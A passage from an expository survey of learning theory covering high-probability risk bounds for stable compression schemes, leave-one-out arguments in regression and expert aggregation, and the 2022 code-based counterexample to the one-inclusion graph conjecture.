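Step 3 fails for an unstable scheme, because the scheme may keep different points when it is given only half of the sample. The older proof for general schemes instead considers every set of k examples that the scheme might keep. For 10 examples out of 10,000 there are about 3 × 10³³ such sets, compared with 184,756 choices of blocks. The logarithm of the number of sets grows like k·log(n/k), while the number of block choices does not depend on n. Floyd and Warmuth showed in 1995 that some compression schemes need the extra factor of log(n/k).

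The table compares the bounds for k = 10 and n = 10,000, with their constants.

| Bound | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with Markov's inequality | 0.020 | 1.0 | above 1 |
| Floyd and Warmuth, any compression scheme | 0.0082 | 0.0086 | 0.0093 |
| Zhivotovskiy, stable schemes | 0.0082 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, stable schemes | 0.0034 | 0.0042 | 0.0055 |

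The block proof uses only half of the sample to test the predictor, which loosens its bound by a factor of two, so the bound is only modestly tighter than the general one here. At a million examples and δ = 0.001, it is tighter by more than a factor of three.

The bound is also informative for small samples. The botanist's smallest-interval learner has k = 2, so with 99 seeds its risk is below 0.12 on 95% of samples and below 0.16 on 99%. Chebyshev's inequality gave 0.18 and 0.37. When temperatures are uniform and every seed germinates, the true values are about 0.05 and 0.07, but the block bound holds for any distribution of temperatures.

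### Back to the maximum-margin separator

In p dimensions, we can determine the weight vector w of a separator through the origin by keeping at most p support vectors, or p+1 with an offset term. The scheme is stable because w is the shortest vector that satisfies the conditions from the kept points. Restoring any of the other training points adds only conditions that w already meets, so w is still the shortest.

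The general bound for empirical risk minimizers had given this separator a risk of order (p·log(n/p) + log(1/δ))/n. Zhivotovskiy proved bounds of order p·log(1/δ)/n for the separator and (p·log p + log(1/δ))/n for a majority vote of three separators, trained on the first third, the first two thirds and all of the sample. The vote errs only where at least two of the three err, and examples that fall in the first separator's error region help to train the others there. Bousquet and colleagues then removed the log p factor without needing a vote, which gave the single separator the optimal order, (p + log(1/δ))/n. This was the first proof that a learner whose output is always a half-space can reach the optimal rate for half-spaces. Hanneke's optimal learner of 2015 takes a majority vote, so its output is usually not a half-space.

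In the earlier example with 100 binary coordinates, the block bound needs about 3,100 examples to guarantee a risk of at most 0.1 on 99.9% of samples. Chervonenkis's counting argument needs about 66,000, and Markov's inequality needs a million.

When p is very large, one would like to replace it with the number of support vectors actually found. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved a version of the block bound in which k can depend on the sample. They divide the failure probability δ among all possible sizes, giving size k a share of δ/((k+1)(k+2)). These shares add up to δ, so the bounds for all sizes hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. One can therefore train the separator, count the support vectors and use that number as k, with ln((k+1)(k+2)/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For 25 support vectors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the bound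 puts the risk below 0.0097, even in a million dimensions.

The same theorem gives a margin bound for the perceptron, which changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. The perceptron goes through the sample repeatedly until it completes a pass without errors. Deleting examples on which it never erred does not affect the run, so the kept points are the examples on which it erred. If the classifier has no offset, Novikoff's theorem limits their number to r²/γ², where r is the length of the longest example and γ is the margin. The risk bound is then of order (r²/γ² + log(1/δ))/n. Littlestone had obtained a bound of this order in 1989, but only by saving every intermediate classifier and choosing among them with held-out data.

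Hanneke and Kontorovich state the same margin bound for the maximum-margin separator. This would remove a logarithm from earlier results, but their proof has a gap. They call an example *essential* if removing it changes the separator. Their proof relies on a claim, which they attribute to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that at most r²/γ² examples are essential. The margin argument given earlier limits only the number of leave-one-out mistakes, and there can be many more essential examples.

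For instance, take 100 examples in 101 dimensions, half with each label. After multiplying by its label, each example has a 1 in the first coordinate, a 1 in a coordinate of its own, and zeros elsewhere. The shortest weight vector w has 100/101 in the first coordinate and 1/101 in each of the others. Its squared length is 100/101 and r² is 2, so r²/γ² is about 1.98. Removing any example sets that example's own coordinate of w to zero, so all 100 examples are essential. The learner still makes no leave-one-out mistakes, because without an offset each hidden example scores 0.99. This case shows that the published proof is incomplete, though it does not refute the margin bound. It also shows that a learner can make no leave-one-out mistakes on a sample and still depend on every point in it.

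### The closure algorithm

For axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the training points labeled 1 determine the closure algorithm's output. For a general intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, at most d training points determine the output.

The *closure* of some points is the smallest set in the class that contains them. Let A be a smallest group of positive training points with the same closure as all of them together. No point of A lies in the closure of the others, because removing such a point would leave a smaller group with the same closure. So for any subset B of A, the closure of B contains no other point of A. The class can therefore label A in every possible way, so A has at most d points.

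Deleting training points outside A leaves the closure unchanged, so the scheme is stable and the block bound applies with k = d. Researchers had already proved by other methods that this one-inclusion rule achieves the optimal rate, but Bousquet and colleagues point out that the block bound has better constants.

Zhivotovskiy had also obtained the optimal order in 2017 for schemes with one further property, that removing a kept point leaves the other kept points in place. Intervals and rectangles have this property. If the botanist discards the coldest germinated seed, the warmest still marks its end of the interval. To count the bad hidden sets, we can then examine the kept points one by one and mark each as hidden or visible. A visible point stays among the kept points from then on, so there are at most k visible marks and q hidden ones. This reduces the number of bad sets from k^q to at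 most (k+q choose q), which gives a bound of order (k + log(1/δ))/n.

### Which learners this leaves out

The every-sample reading of the 1974 question now has a positive answer, with the optimal rate, for any learner with a stable scheme of fixed size in the realizable setting. That includes the maximum-margin separator in a fixed dimension, the method that led Vapnik and Chervonenkis to the question. Hanneke and Kontorovich's version also gives a guarantee for a single sample, but it is based on the number of kept points. The parity learner showed that a small leave-one-out error on that sample would not be enough.

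Their paper extends the method to some learners that are not themselves stable. An empirical risk minimizer may choose erratically among the rules that fit the sample. But in the realizable setting it can err only at points where two fitting rules disagree, and a few examples often determine that region. In the botanist's problem, those examples are the coldest and warmest seeds that germinated and the nearest failures on either side. With 10,000 seeds and δ = 0.001, every interval that fits such a sample has risk below 0.0032. If no seed germinated, many tiny intervals fit between the failures, and no small set of examples determines where they disagree. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, a 2024 paper, uses the same kind of small set of examples to study how fast the risk of empirical risk minimizers falls.

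Some classes have no stable scheme of bounded size whose output always lies in the class. Suppose a class consists of the rules that are 1 on exactly one of 1,600 points, the true rule's 1 is at a point of probability zero, and the other 1,599 points are equally likely. A learner restricted to the class must predict 1 at exactly one point, and it errs unless it picks the right one. To be certain, it has to see all the others, which takes about 12,700 draws on average. An improper learner can predict 0 everywhere and make no mistakes. Bousquet and colleagues showed that if a class contains configurations like this of every size, learners restricted to it cannot avoid the extra logarithm.

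Improper schemes avoid that obstacle, but a small one may be hard to find. According to *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024), a well-known general construction can have size exponential in the dimension. It is based on boosting, which combines many weak rules by a weighted vote. *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024) extends the theory by letting the scheme choose its kept points at random, and uses this to bound the risk of a boosting algorithm.

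Two papers apply the stable bound in other settings. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses it for models that build an answer one symbol at a time, where it reduces the number of examples needed for risk ε by a factor of log(1/ε). *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) studies decisions chosen to satisfy a random sample of constraints, where the risk is the probability of violating a new constraint. It falls back on the stable bound when a stronger condition fails.

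The theory does not cover the one-inclusion graph algorithm in general. Deleting one training point changes the graph for every test point, and the new orientations need not agree with the old ones. For the rules that are 1 on at most one point, the algorithm can therefore lack a small set of kept points even though it makes at most one leave-one-out mistake on every sample. The block proof then does not apply.

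## Regression and expert aggregation: optimal on average, poor in the tail, 2002 to 2026

In the realizable setting, risk is never negative, so any bound on expected risk implies at least the tail bound given by Markov's inequality. In regression, usually no rule fits the data perfectly, so we compare the learner's risk with that of the best rule in the class. The difference, called the excess risk, can be negative. A leave-one-out argument may therefore give an optimal bound on the mean even though the excess risk stays large on a fixed share of samples, whatever the sample size.

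### Shrinking the prediction at unusual inputs

Each input x is now a vector with d coordinates, where d no longer denotes the VC dimension. The label y is a real number, and the loss is squared error. The class consists of the linear functions ⟨w, x⟩. Least squares uses the weight vector ŵ that minimizes the total squared error on the training sample. Its predictions are least reliable at inputs far from the training inputs, where a small error in ŵ produces a large error in the prediction.

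Forster and Warmuth (2002), in *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds*, shrink the prediction at such inputs. Let A be the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training inputs and the new input x. The *leverage* of x is h = xᵀA⁺x, where A⁺ is the inverse of A (or the pseudoinverse, if A has none). It lies between 0 and 1. Their prediction is

(1 − h)²·⟨ŵ, x⟩.

In one dimension, the leverage h of a new input x is x² divided by the sum of all the squared inputs, including x². With 99 training inputs equal to 1, a new input of 1 has leverage 0.01, and the rule shrinks the least-squares prediction by 2%. A new input of 10 has leverage 0.50, and the rule shrinks the prediction by 75%. Because the shrinkage depends on x, the predictor is not linear, so the learner is improper.

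In the agnostic setting, we modify the leave-one-out argument by comparing the leave-one-out error on a list of n+1 examples with the smallest average loss that any rule in the class has on that list. The mean of that smallest loss is at most the risk of the best rule in the class, because the minimizing rule can depend on the list. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected gap between the leave-one-out error and the smallest average loss.

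To bound the gap, let hᵢ be the leverage of xᵢ in the full list, and let zᵢ = (Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼxⱼ)ᵀA⁺xᵢ, which does not involve yᵢ.

1. When example i is hidden, the Forster–Warmuth prediction equals (1 − hᵢ)zᵢ.
2. Least squares on the full list predicts zᵢ + hᵢyᵢ at the same input.
3. Subtracting the squared error of the full-list prediction from that of the held-out one leaves (2hᵢ − hᵢ²)(yᵢ² − zᵢ²), which is at most 2hᵢyᵢ². The terms linear in yᵢ cancel, and Forster and Warmuth chose the shrinkage factor to make them do so.
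4. The leverages sum to the dimension of the space that the inputs span, which is at most d.

If the labels lie between −Y and Y, the expected excess risk is at most 2dY²/(n+1). The learner does not need to know Y. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and Y = 1, the bound is 0.002. Forster and Warmuth also proved that, for large n, no learner can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two for all distributions. They could not prove a bound of order 1/n for ordinary least squares.

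Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, use a theorem of Shamir to point out that every learner restricted to linear functions has expected excess risk of order m² on some distribution with labels between −m and m. This is no better than predicting 0 everywhere.

Mourtada and colleagues also weakened the assumption on the labels. The bound in step 3 involves yᵢ only through its square, and hᵢ depends only on the inputs, so it is enough for the mean of y² given x to be at most m² for every x. This allows heavy-tailed labels. They show that without some such limit, no learner has a useful guarantee over all input distributions.

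They proved a similar bound, 8m²d/(n+1), for a simpler learner that clips least-squares predictions to the range from −m to m. The proof uses an identity: the full-list error at xᵢ is exactly (1 − hᵢ) times the held-out error, so the two are close unless the leverage hᵢ is high. Earlier analyses of this learner had an extra factor of log n and another term that did not vanish as n grew.

### Eight samples in a hundred

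The same paper shows that both learners can still do badly on a fixed share of samples. The construction needs only one dimension. Each example is *common* (input 1, label 1) with probability 1 − 1/n and *rare* (input √n, label 0) with probability 1/n.

No line through the origin fits both the common examples and the rare input. A slope of 1 fits the common examples but predicts √n at the rare input, and the squared error of n there adds substantially to the risk even though the input is rare. The best slope is about 1/2, with risk about 1/2.

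Let K be the number of rare examples in the training sample. For large n, K is roughly Poisson with mean 1. The least-squares slope is about 1/(K+1), so the common examples set the slope only if the sample contains no rare ones. The table gives the excess risk for each K in the limit of large n, computed from the formulas above.

| Rare examples in the sample | Share of samples | Least squares | Clipped least squares | Forster–Warmuth |
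|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 18% | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 6% | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 4 or more | 2% | at least +0.18 | at least +0.14 | at least +0.16 |
| Mean | | +0.21 | −0.28 | −0.23 |

When the sample has no rare examples, the Forster–Warmuth predictor is correct at the common input and shrinks its prediction at √n to a quarter of the least-squares value. It beats the best line by 0.44 because no line can do both. When the sample has three or more rare examples, the slope is too low for the common inputs, where almost all test examples fall, and the shrinkage at √n does not correct this.

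The bound on the mean holds by a wide margin, but the excess risk is at least 0.09 on about 8% of samples, and this share does not fall as n grows. In their proof, Mourtada and colleagues show that the excess risk is at least 0.1 on every sample with K ≥ 4 when n ≥ 16.

In this example, the distribution changes with n because the rare input moves further out and becomes rarer as n grows. If the distribution were fixed, the number of rare examples would grow with the sample and the slope would settle near its best value. The construction rules out a high-probability bound that holds for every distribution, although the expected bound of order d/n does hold for all of them.

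### Where Markov's inequality breaks down

The proof of Markov's inequality can drop the samples where the quantity is below t because they contribute at least zero to the mean. If excess risk can be negative, those samples may contribute a large negative amount, so the mean can be near zero even when large losses are frequent.

Markov's inequality still applies to the risk itself, but the bound it gives is weak. In the example, the best risk is about 0.5, so for n = 10,000 the expected risk of the Forster–Warmuth predictor is at most about 0.5002. The inequality then shows only that the risk reaches 0.6 on at most about 83% of samples.

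The usual remedy for a weak tail, training on separate parts of the sample and keeping the best result, fails for the same reason. It does work for the one-inclusion graph algorithm, because Markov's inequality guarantees that each part has a decent chance of producing a good classifier. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that an improper learner has no such guarantee under noise. According to *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023), a published high-probability result for logistic regression by Foster and colleagues was incorrect because it boosted an improper learner in this way.

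Markov's inequality would apply again if the learner were restricted to linear functions, but the bound on the mean would be lost. An exception is when the second moments of the inputs are known in advance. Linear regression then reduces to estimating the mean of a random vector, and a learner that outputs a linear function has expected excess risk at most m²d/n. Its excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality bounds the tail, and Mourtada and colleagues remark that this tail bound is essentially the best possible for this learner. Replacing the sample mean with a more robust estimate improves the tail bound to order m²(d + log(1/δ))/n.

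### A repair that uses midpoints

For unknown second moments, Mourtada and colleagues constructed an improper learner whose excess risk is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of order

m²(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

It uses three samples of n examples each. The learner uses the first to replace the clipped linear functions with a finite list of candidates, and the second to eliminate candidates that others clearly beat. To compare two candidates, it splits the sample into blocks, averages the difference in loss within each block, and takes the median of these averages, so that a few extreme labels cannot decide the outcome. It then forms the midpoint of every pair of survivors by averaging their predictions, and uses the third sample to choose among the midpoints.

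The midpoints help because squared error is curved. The midpoint of two functions g and h has a risk lower than the average of their risks by a quarter of the mean of (g(X) − h(X))². Let D be the largest root-mean-square difference between survivors, and let a² be the target rate.

- Every survivor has risk within 4aD + 5a² of the best candidate.
- Choosing among the midpoints adds an error of at most 2aD.
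- Some pair of survivors differs by at least D/2, so its midpoint gains at least D²/16.

The excess over the best candidate is therefore at most 6aD + 5a² − D²/16, which is largest at D = 48a, where it equals 149a². When the survivors are close together, the possible error is small, and when they are far apart, the gain from the midpoint offsets it. The learner must be given m and δ in advance, and the factor log(n/d) makes its bound slightly larger than the rate for known second moments.

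### Two experts and a nearly fair coin

Mixing the predictions of experts leads to the same difficulty. Given M fixed functions, called *experts*, we want to predict nearly as well as the best of them. The expert with the smallest training error can have excess risk of order √((log M)/n), and no other way of picking one expert is better in general. A mixture can reach (log M)/n in expectation. *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) describes this as the optimal rate both in expectation and in probability.

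The standard mixture, *exponential weights*, predicts a weighted average of the experts' predictions. Each expert's weight is proportional to exp(−L/τ), where L is the expert's total loss on the sample and τ is a constant called the temperature. When the temperature is low, nearly all the weight goes to the expert with the lowest loss, and when it is high, the weights are nearly equal.

For a small example, let one expert always predict 1 and the other always predict 0, and let each label be 1 with probability 0.505. The first expert is better, by a gap of g = 0.01 in risk. If the worse expert has weight q, the excess risk of the mixture under squared error is

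g·q − q(1 − q).

The first term is the added risk from relying on the worse expert. The second is the reduction in risk from hedging, since a prediction near 1/2 has risk about 1/4, while each expert alone has risk about 1/2.

With 10,000 examples and τ = 4, the ones outnumber the zeros by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. In about one sample in ten, the zeros outnumber the ones by at least 28. The worse expert then has over 99.9% of the weight, and the excess risk is at least 0.009, whereas (log M + log(1/δ))/n at δ = 0.1 is 0.0003. In about 4% of samples, the counts are within 8 of each other, both experts have substantial weight, and the mixture beats the better expert by 0.10 to 0.25. These rare large gains outweigh the more frequent small losses, so the mean excess risk is about −0.008.

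If the gap g shrinks like 1/√n, this pattern holds at every sample size, with losses of order 1/√n on a constant share of samples. Lecué and Mendelson proved that exponential weights are suboptimal with constant probability at every temperature up to order √n/log n. In *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012), Dai, Rigollet and Zhang found the same weakness at constant temperatures when the inputs are fixed and the noise is Gaussian. They also proposed a different way of choosing the weights.

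### Averaging over the run is not enough

Averaging is one way to try to smooth out these fluctuations. The *progressive mixture* computes exponential weights on the first i examples for every i from 0 to n and averages the n+1 resulting predictors. For squared error with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, its expected excess risk is at most 2(log M)/(n+1).

*Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* (Audibert, 2007) showed that the progressive mixture rule's excess risk nevertheless has too heavy a tail. With two experts like those above, the excess risk is still g·q − q(1 − q), where q is now the worse expert's average weight over the run. It is positive only if the better expert's average weight, 1 − q, is below g. For that to happen, the sample must favor the worse expert almost from the beginning and hardly ever switch to favoring the better one.

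Audibert's proof treats the running count of labels as a random walk. He sets g to be of order √((log n)/n) and considers the samples on which the wrong label gains an early lead of order log n and keeps it. From then on, the better expert has weight at most 1/(n+1), and the excess risk is at least of order √((log n)/n). Such samples have probability at least n⁻ᶜ for some constant C. At that failure probability, the optimal bound for two experts would be of order (log n)/n.

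This failure is weaker than the ones above. The theorem rules out a bound with the optimal dependence on δ, but because the bad samples become rarer as n grows, it does not establish a loss of order 1/√n at a fixed δ such as 0.05. Audibert also proved that the excess is at most of order √(log(1/δ)/n) + (log M)/n.

His remedy, like the midpoints of Mourtada and colleagues, allows limited mixing. It finds the expert with the smallest training error, draws a segment from that expert to each of the others, and picks the point on these segments with the smallest training error. The result mixes at most two experts, and its excess risk is of order log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1−δ.

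### An inequality that holds on every sample

The bound for progressive mixtures left open whether exponential weights computed once on the whole sample also have optimal expected excess risk. Lecué and Mendelson had shown that they do not if the temperature is too low, and asked whether they do at higher temperatures. In *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) proved that they do at a sufficiently high constant temperature. They credit exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof.

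They first prove an inequality for any fixed list of N = n+1 examples, with no probability involved. For squared error with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, and any τ ≥ 4,

leave-one-out error ≤ smallest average loss of any expert + τ(log M)/N.

Let pⱼ be the weight of expert j on the full list. Hiding example i removes one loss from each expert's total. This multiplies pⱼ by exp(ℓᵢⱼ/τ), where ℓᵢⱼ is expert j's loss on that example, before we rescale the weights to sum to 1. The hidden example thus shifts weight towards the experts that do badly on it. The main step is to show that this shift costs no more than mixing gains:

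squared error of the shifted mixture on example i ≤ Σⱼ pⱼℓᵢⱼ.

To see this, draw an expert with the full-list weights, let V be the distance between its prediction and the hidden label, and let r² be the mean of V². Consider the function φ(v) = exp(v²/τ)/(v + r). For τ ≥ 4 it never increases between 0 and 1, so

(v − r)·exp(v²/τ) = φ(v)(v² − r²) ≤ φ(r)(v² − r²)

both for v above r and for v below it. The right side has mean zero when v = V. Hence the mean of V under the shifted weights is at most r. The shifted mixture's prediction is no further from the label than that mean, so its squared error is at most r², which is the claim.

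Summing over all hidden examples bounds the total leave-one-out loss by Σⱼ pⱼLⱼ, the average of the experts' total losses under the full-list weights. By a standard property of exponential weights, this average exceeds the smallest total by at most τ log M. Dividing by N gives the inequality.

For random examples, taking means on both sides, as for linear regression, turns this into

E R(S) ≤ risk of the best expert + τ(log M)/(n+1).

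For 1,000 experts, 10,000 examples and τ = 4, the excess is at most 0.0028. A cruder proof would bound the effect of the shift by a factor of exp(1/τ), about 1.28 here, which would multiply the best expert's loss and leave an excess that does not vanish as n grows. The theorem also covers other bounded losses if they are curved enough and τ is large enough.

Høgsgaard and colleagues state that their bound controls only the mean, and that exponential weights are suboptimal in probability at every temperature. Lecué and Mendelson showed this for temperatures up to order √n/log n. For higher temperatures, Høgsgaard and colleagues give an example in which every label is 0, one expert predicts 0, and all the others predict n^(−1/4). The weights are so close to equal that the wrong experts together have at least half the total weight. The excess risk is then at least 1/(4√n) on *every* sample,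 even though the number of experts grows at most polynomially in n.

### Choosing experts under other losses

Absolute error has no curvature, so the argument above does not apply to it. Qian and Xu (2026), in *Multiplicative Oracle Inequalities for Transductive Learning via Level-Set Aggregation*, proved fixed-sample leave-one-out bounds for a wide range of losses by accepting a constant factor on the best expert's loss. To predict on a hidden example, their method first takes several tolerances t and, for each one, averages the predictions of all experts whose total loss on the visible examples is within t of the smallest. It then takes the median of these averages.

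The median is needed because some tolerances are bad, and nobody can tell which without the hidden label. If losses are at most 1, hiding an example changes each expert's total by at most 1, so the group of experts at tolerance t without that example lies between the full-sample groups at t−1 and t+1. A tolerance is good if the larger of these two full-sample groups is at most a constant factor bigger than the smaller one. The number of experts can grow by a constant factor only about log M times before it reaches M. Most tolerances in a grid of a few times log M are therefore good, and the median stays close to their predictions.

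For convex losses between 0 and 1 that grow with the distance from the label, Gao and Qian state the resulting bound as eight times the best expert's average loss plus 104(log M)/n. With M = 1,000 experts and n = 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.07 if the best expert has zero loss. If the best expert's average loss is 0.1, the bound is 0.87, which is barely informative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Qian and Xu also apply the method to classification, density estimation and logistic regression, with extra logarithmic factors in some cases. On random data, their leave-one-out inequality bounds the expected risk, but they give no tail bound.

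Gao and Qian removed the factor of eight in November 2026, under the further restriction that each prediction must be the value of some expert at that input. Two experts that predict 0 and 1 then leave no way to predict 1/2. Let B be the largest possible loss and r an upper limit on the best expert's average loss. The smallest excess that a rule can guarantee on every such sample is of order

√(B·r·(log M)/n) + B(log M)/n,

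or B, if that is smaller. One deterministic rule achieves this for all r at once. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 examples and B = 1, the expression is 0.0007 for r = 0 and 0.009 for r = 0.1. The result covers every bounded loss that vanishes at zero and is a continuous, nondecreasing function of the absolute error, even if it is not convex.

The rule starts from exponential weights. If it could draw an expert at random with these weights, its expected loss would be the weighted average of the experts' losses, which is easy to bound. A deterministic rule must instead replace each set of weights with a single expert, chosen so that the rounding errors nearly cancel for every possible labeling. Gao and Qian achieve this with the recently proved Komlós conjecture, which states that for any collection of vectors of length at most 1, one can choose plus and minus signs so that every coordinate of the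 signed sum stays below a universal constant. The resulting upper bound has a constant of 2¹⁵, so even with a perfect expert among 1,000, it falls below 1 only beyond about 226,000 examples.

Like the other fixed-sample inequalities, this one bounds only the expected loss on random data. Even though the rule predicts only values given by experts, it may follow different experts at different inputs, so it can have lower risk than every single expert. Its excess risk can then be negative, and Markov's inequality, which requires a nonnegative variable, still does not apply.

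### Scoring experts at the midpoint

Van der Hoeven and colleagues obtained a high-probability bound by changing how exponential weights scores experts. Their learner goes through the sample once, predicting each label before using it, and then averages all its predictors, as the progressive mixture does. But it scores each expert by the loss at the midpoint between the expert's prediction and the learner's current prediction.

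In the two-expert example, suppose the learner predicts 0 because the zeros took an early lead. The worse expert's midpoint is then 0, with an average loss of about 1/2. The better expert's midpoint is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 whatever the label. The better expert's loss is therefore lower by about 1/4 per example, although the experts' true risks differ by only 0.01, and the learner soon moves towards 1/2. Audibert's proof relies on a long run on the wrong side, but such a run can no longer keep the weight on one expert.

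In the proof for squared error with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, Dₜ is the learner's loss minus the best expert's loss on example t.

1. By convexity, the excess risk of the averaged predictor is at most the average excess risk of the predictors along the way. The excess risk of predictor t is the mean of Dₜ given the earlier examples.
2. A concentration inequality for sequences shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the sum of these means is at most ΣDₜ + ΣDₜ²/16 + 16 log(1/δ). The squared terms represent the sampling noise.
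3. Because the loss is curved, Dₜ is at most twice the corresponding difference in midpoint scores, minus Dₜ²/16. Adding this up cancels the squared terms from step 2.
4. Exponential weights keep the learner's total midpoint score within 2 log M of the best expert's.

With probability at least 1−δ, the excess risk is therefore at most

(4 log M + 16 log(1/δ))/n.

For two experts, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.004. Ordinary exponential weights have an excess risk above 0.009, more than twice that bound, on about one sample in ten. At δ = 0.001 the bound rises only to 0.011. The proof doesn't require the excess risk to be nonnegative, so the learner can be improper.

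The general theorem applies to any online learner whose total loss stays close to that of the best rule in the class, provided the loss is *exp-concave*, a curvature condition that squared error and logarithmic loss satisfy on bounded ranges. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use it to prove the high-probability bound for logistic regression that the flawed boosting argument was meant to establish. Their method for linear regression is computationally efficient and reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. To estimate a distribution on d outcomes, they average only the later predictors, which removes a factor of log n.

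The method requires the curvature in step 3, which 0–1 loss lacks, so it does not help the one-inclusion graph algorithm. That algorithm's heavy tail must have a different cause, because its excess risk is never negative in the realizable setting.

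## The 2022 counterexample

The one-inclusion graph algorithm can have a heavy tail because the limit on out-degrees does not prevent many of its mistakes from falling on the same few training samples. Simon still described Warmuth's conjecture as open in 2015. In December 2022, Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted it by choosing orientations that concentrate the mistakes in this way.

### Four points

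The smallest example uses the rules that are 1 on at most one point, on a domain of four points numbered 1 to 4. Every true label is 0. The learner sees the labels of two different points, chosen at random, and follows this rule:

- If the numbers of the two training points add up to a multiple of 5, predict 1 on both unseen points.
- Otherwise, predict 0 on both.

If the sample contains a label 1, no other point can have one, so the learner predicts 0. Only the pairs {1,4} and {2,3} have a sum divisible by 5.

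To find the leave-one-out mistakes, we take each set of three points and hide one point at a time.

| Three points | Training pair with sum 5 | Hidden point that the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3} | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | {1,4} | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | {1,4} | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2,3} | 4 |

Each triple has exactly one mistake. The one-inclusion graph of each triple is the three-pointed star from the earlier example, with the all-zero labeling at the center. The learner's rule points one edge outward, to the labeling with a 1 at the point in the last column, and the other two edges inward. No out-degree exceeds 1, the VC dimension of the class, so this is a valid one-inclusion rule with the best possible limit.

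Now consider the risk under the uniform distribution on the four points. After {1,4} or {2,3}, the predictor is wrong on two points out of four, so its risk is 1/2. After any of the other four pairs, its risk is 0. A third of the training samples therefore have risk 1/2, and the mean risk is 1/6. (The mean is half the leave-one-out error of 1/3 because half of all fresh points are ones the learner has already seen.)

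The same number of mistakes can give a much lower maximum risk. Suppose the learner instead predicts 1 on point 3 after {1,2}, on point 4 after {1,3}, on point 1 after {2,4} and on point 2 after {3,4}, and 0 in every other case. Each triple again has one mistake and the mean risk is again 1/6, but the risk never exceeds 1/4.

### Why random orientations fail

A larger version has 2n points, with n distinct points used for training and the other n unseen. Each set of n+1 points allows at most one mistake. There are n/(n+1) times as many of these sets as training sets, so the average number of mistakes per training set is at most n/(n+1). A predictor that is wrong on all n unseen points makes n mistakes, so by Markov's inequality at most a share 1/(n+1) of the training sets can produce such a predictor. For n = 2 this limit is one third, and the four-point rule reaches it.

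One might hope to get near this limit by picking the outward edge of each graph at random. Fix a training set S. Each unseen point x gives a different set S ∪ {x}, with its own graph, and the outward edge there leads to x with probability 1/(n+1). The n choices are independent, so the probability of t or more mistakes is at most

(n choose t)·(1/(n+1))ᵗ < 1/t!.

With n = 1,000, fewer than one training set in 5,000 should have seven or more mistakes, and seven mistakes give a risk of only 0.0035. Aden-Ali and colleagues calculate that, in general, only about 1/n of training sets have a risk above the order of (log n)/n. Because 1/t! falls faster than exponentially, the number of mistakes under random orientations exceeds the order of 1 + log(1/δ) with probability at most δ, which matches the optimal rate for this class.

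To get a risk of 1/2, the orientations of about n different graphs must all cause errors with the same training set. But two bad training sets can conflict. If {1,4} and {2,4} were both bad in the four-point example, the graph on 1, 2 and 4 would need two outward edges, one to point 2 and one to point 1. The task is therefore to find as many training sets as possible, with no two inside the same set of n+1 points.

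### A code from 1965

Coding theorists had solved almost the same problem. In 1965, Varshamov and Tenengolts designed codes for a channel that may turn a transmitted 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. *Unweighted linear congruences with distinct coordinates and the Varshamov–Tenengolts codes* (Bibak, Kapron and Srinivasan, 2020) gives some data storage and optical communication systems as examples.

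A *Varshamov–Tenengolts code* of length m consists of all m-bit strings in which the sum of the positions of the 1s leaves a fixed remainder a when divided by m+1. Sloane's *On Single-Deletion-Correcting Codes* lists 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111 as the codewords for m = 4 and a = 0. If 1001 arrives as 1000, the positions add up to 1, which is 4 short of a multiple of 5, so the lost 1 was at position 4.

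The two codewords with two 1s are 1001 and 0110, which correspond to the pairs {1,4} and {2,3}. For general n, we write a training set as a string of 2n bits with a 1 at each training point, and add its points modulo 2n+1. The code then has the *unique-neighbor property*, meaning that any set T of n+1 points contains at most one training set whose sum has remainder a.

To prove this, suppose T contains two such training sets.

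1. One of them is T without some point i, and the other is T without some other point j.
2. Their sums differ by j − i. Since both have remainder a, this difference is a multiple of 2n+1.
3. But i and j are different whole numbers between 1 and 2n, so their difference is not zero and is smaller than 2n+1 in size. No such multiple exists.

The bad learner can therefore predict 1 on every unseen point when its training set has remainder a, and 0 otherwise. It makes at most one leave-one-out mistake, and no graph needs two outward edges at its center.

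There are 2n+1 possible remainders, so at least 1/(2n+1) of the training sets have the most common one. Setting a to that remainder gives a risk of 1/2 on all of these sets. For n = 10, the counting formula of Bibak and colleagues gives between 8,796 and 8,799 of the 184,756 training sets for each of the 21 remainders. The code thus gets within about a factor of two of the limit 1/(n+1).

With 100 training points, about one training set in 201 has risk 1/2, while the optimal order at that failure probability is 0.063. With 10,000 training points, about one in 20,001 does, and the optimal order is 0.0011.

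So far the training points have all been different. If we draw them independently, some repeat and the learner sees k ≤ n different points. We choose the most common remainder separately for each k, and the proof of the unique-neighbor property still works. More points remain unseen, so the risk on the bad samples is typically about 0.61 instead of 0.5.

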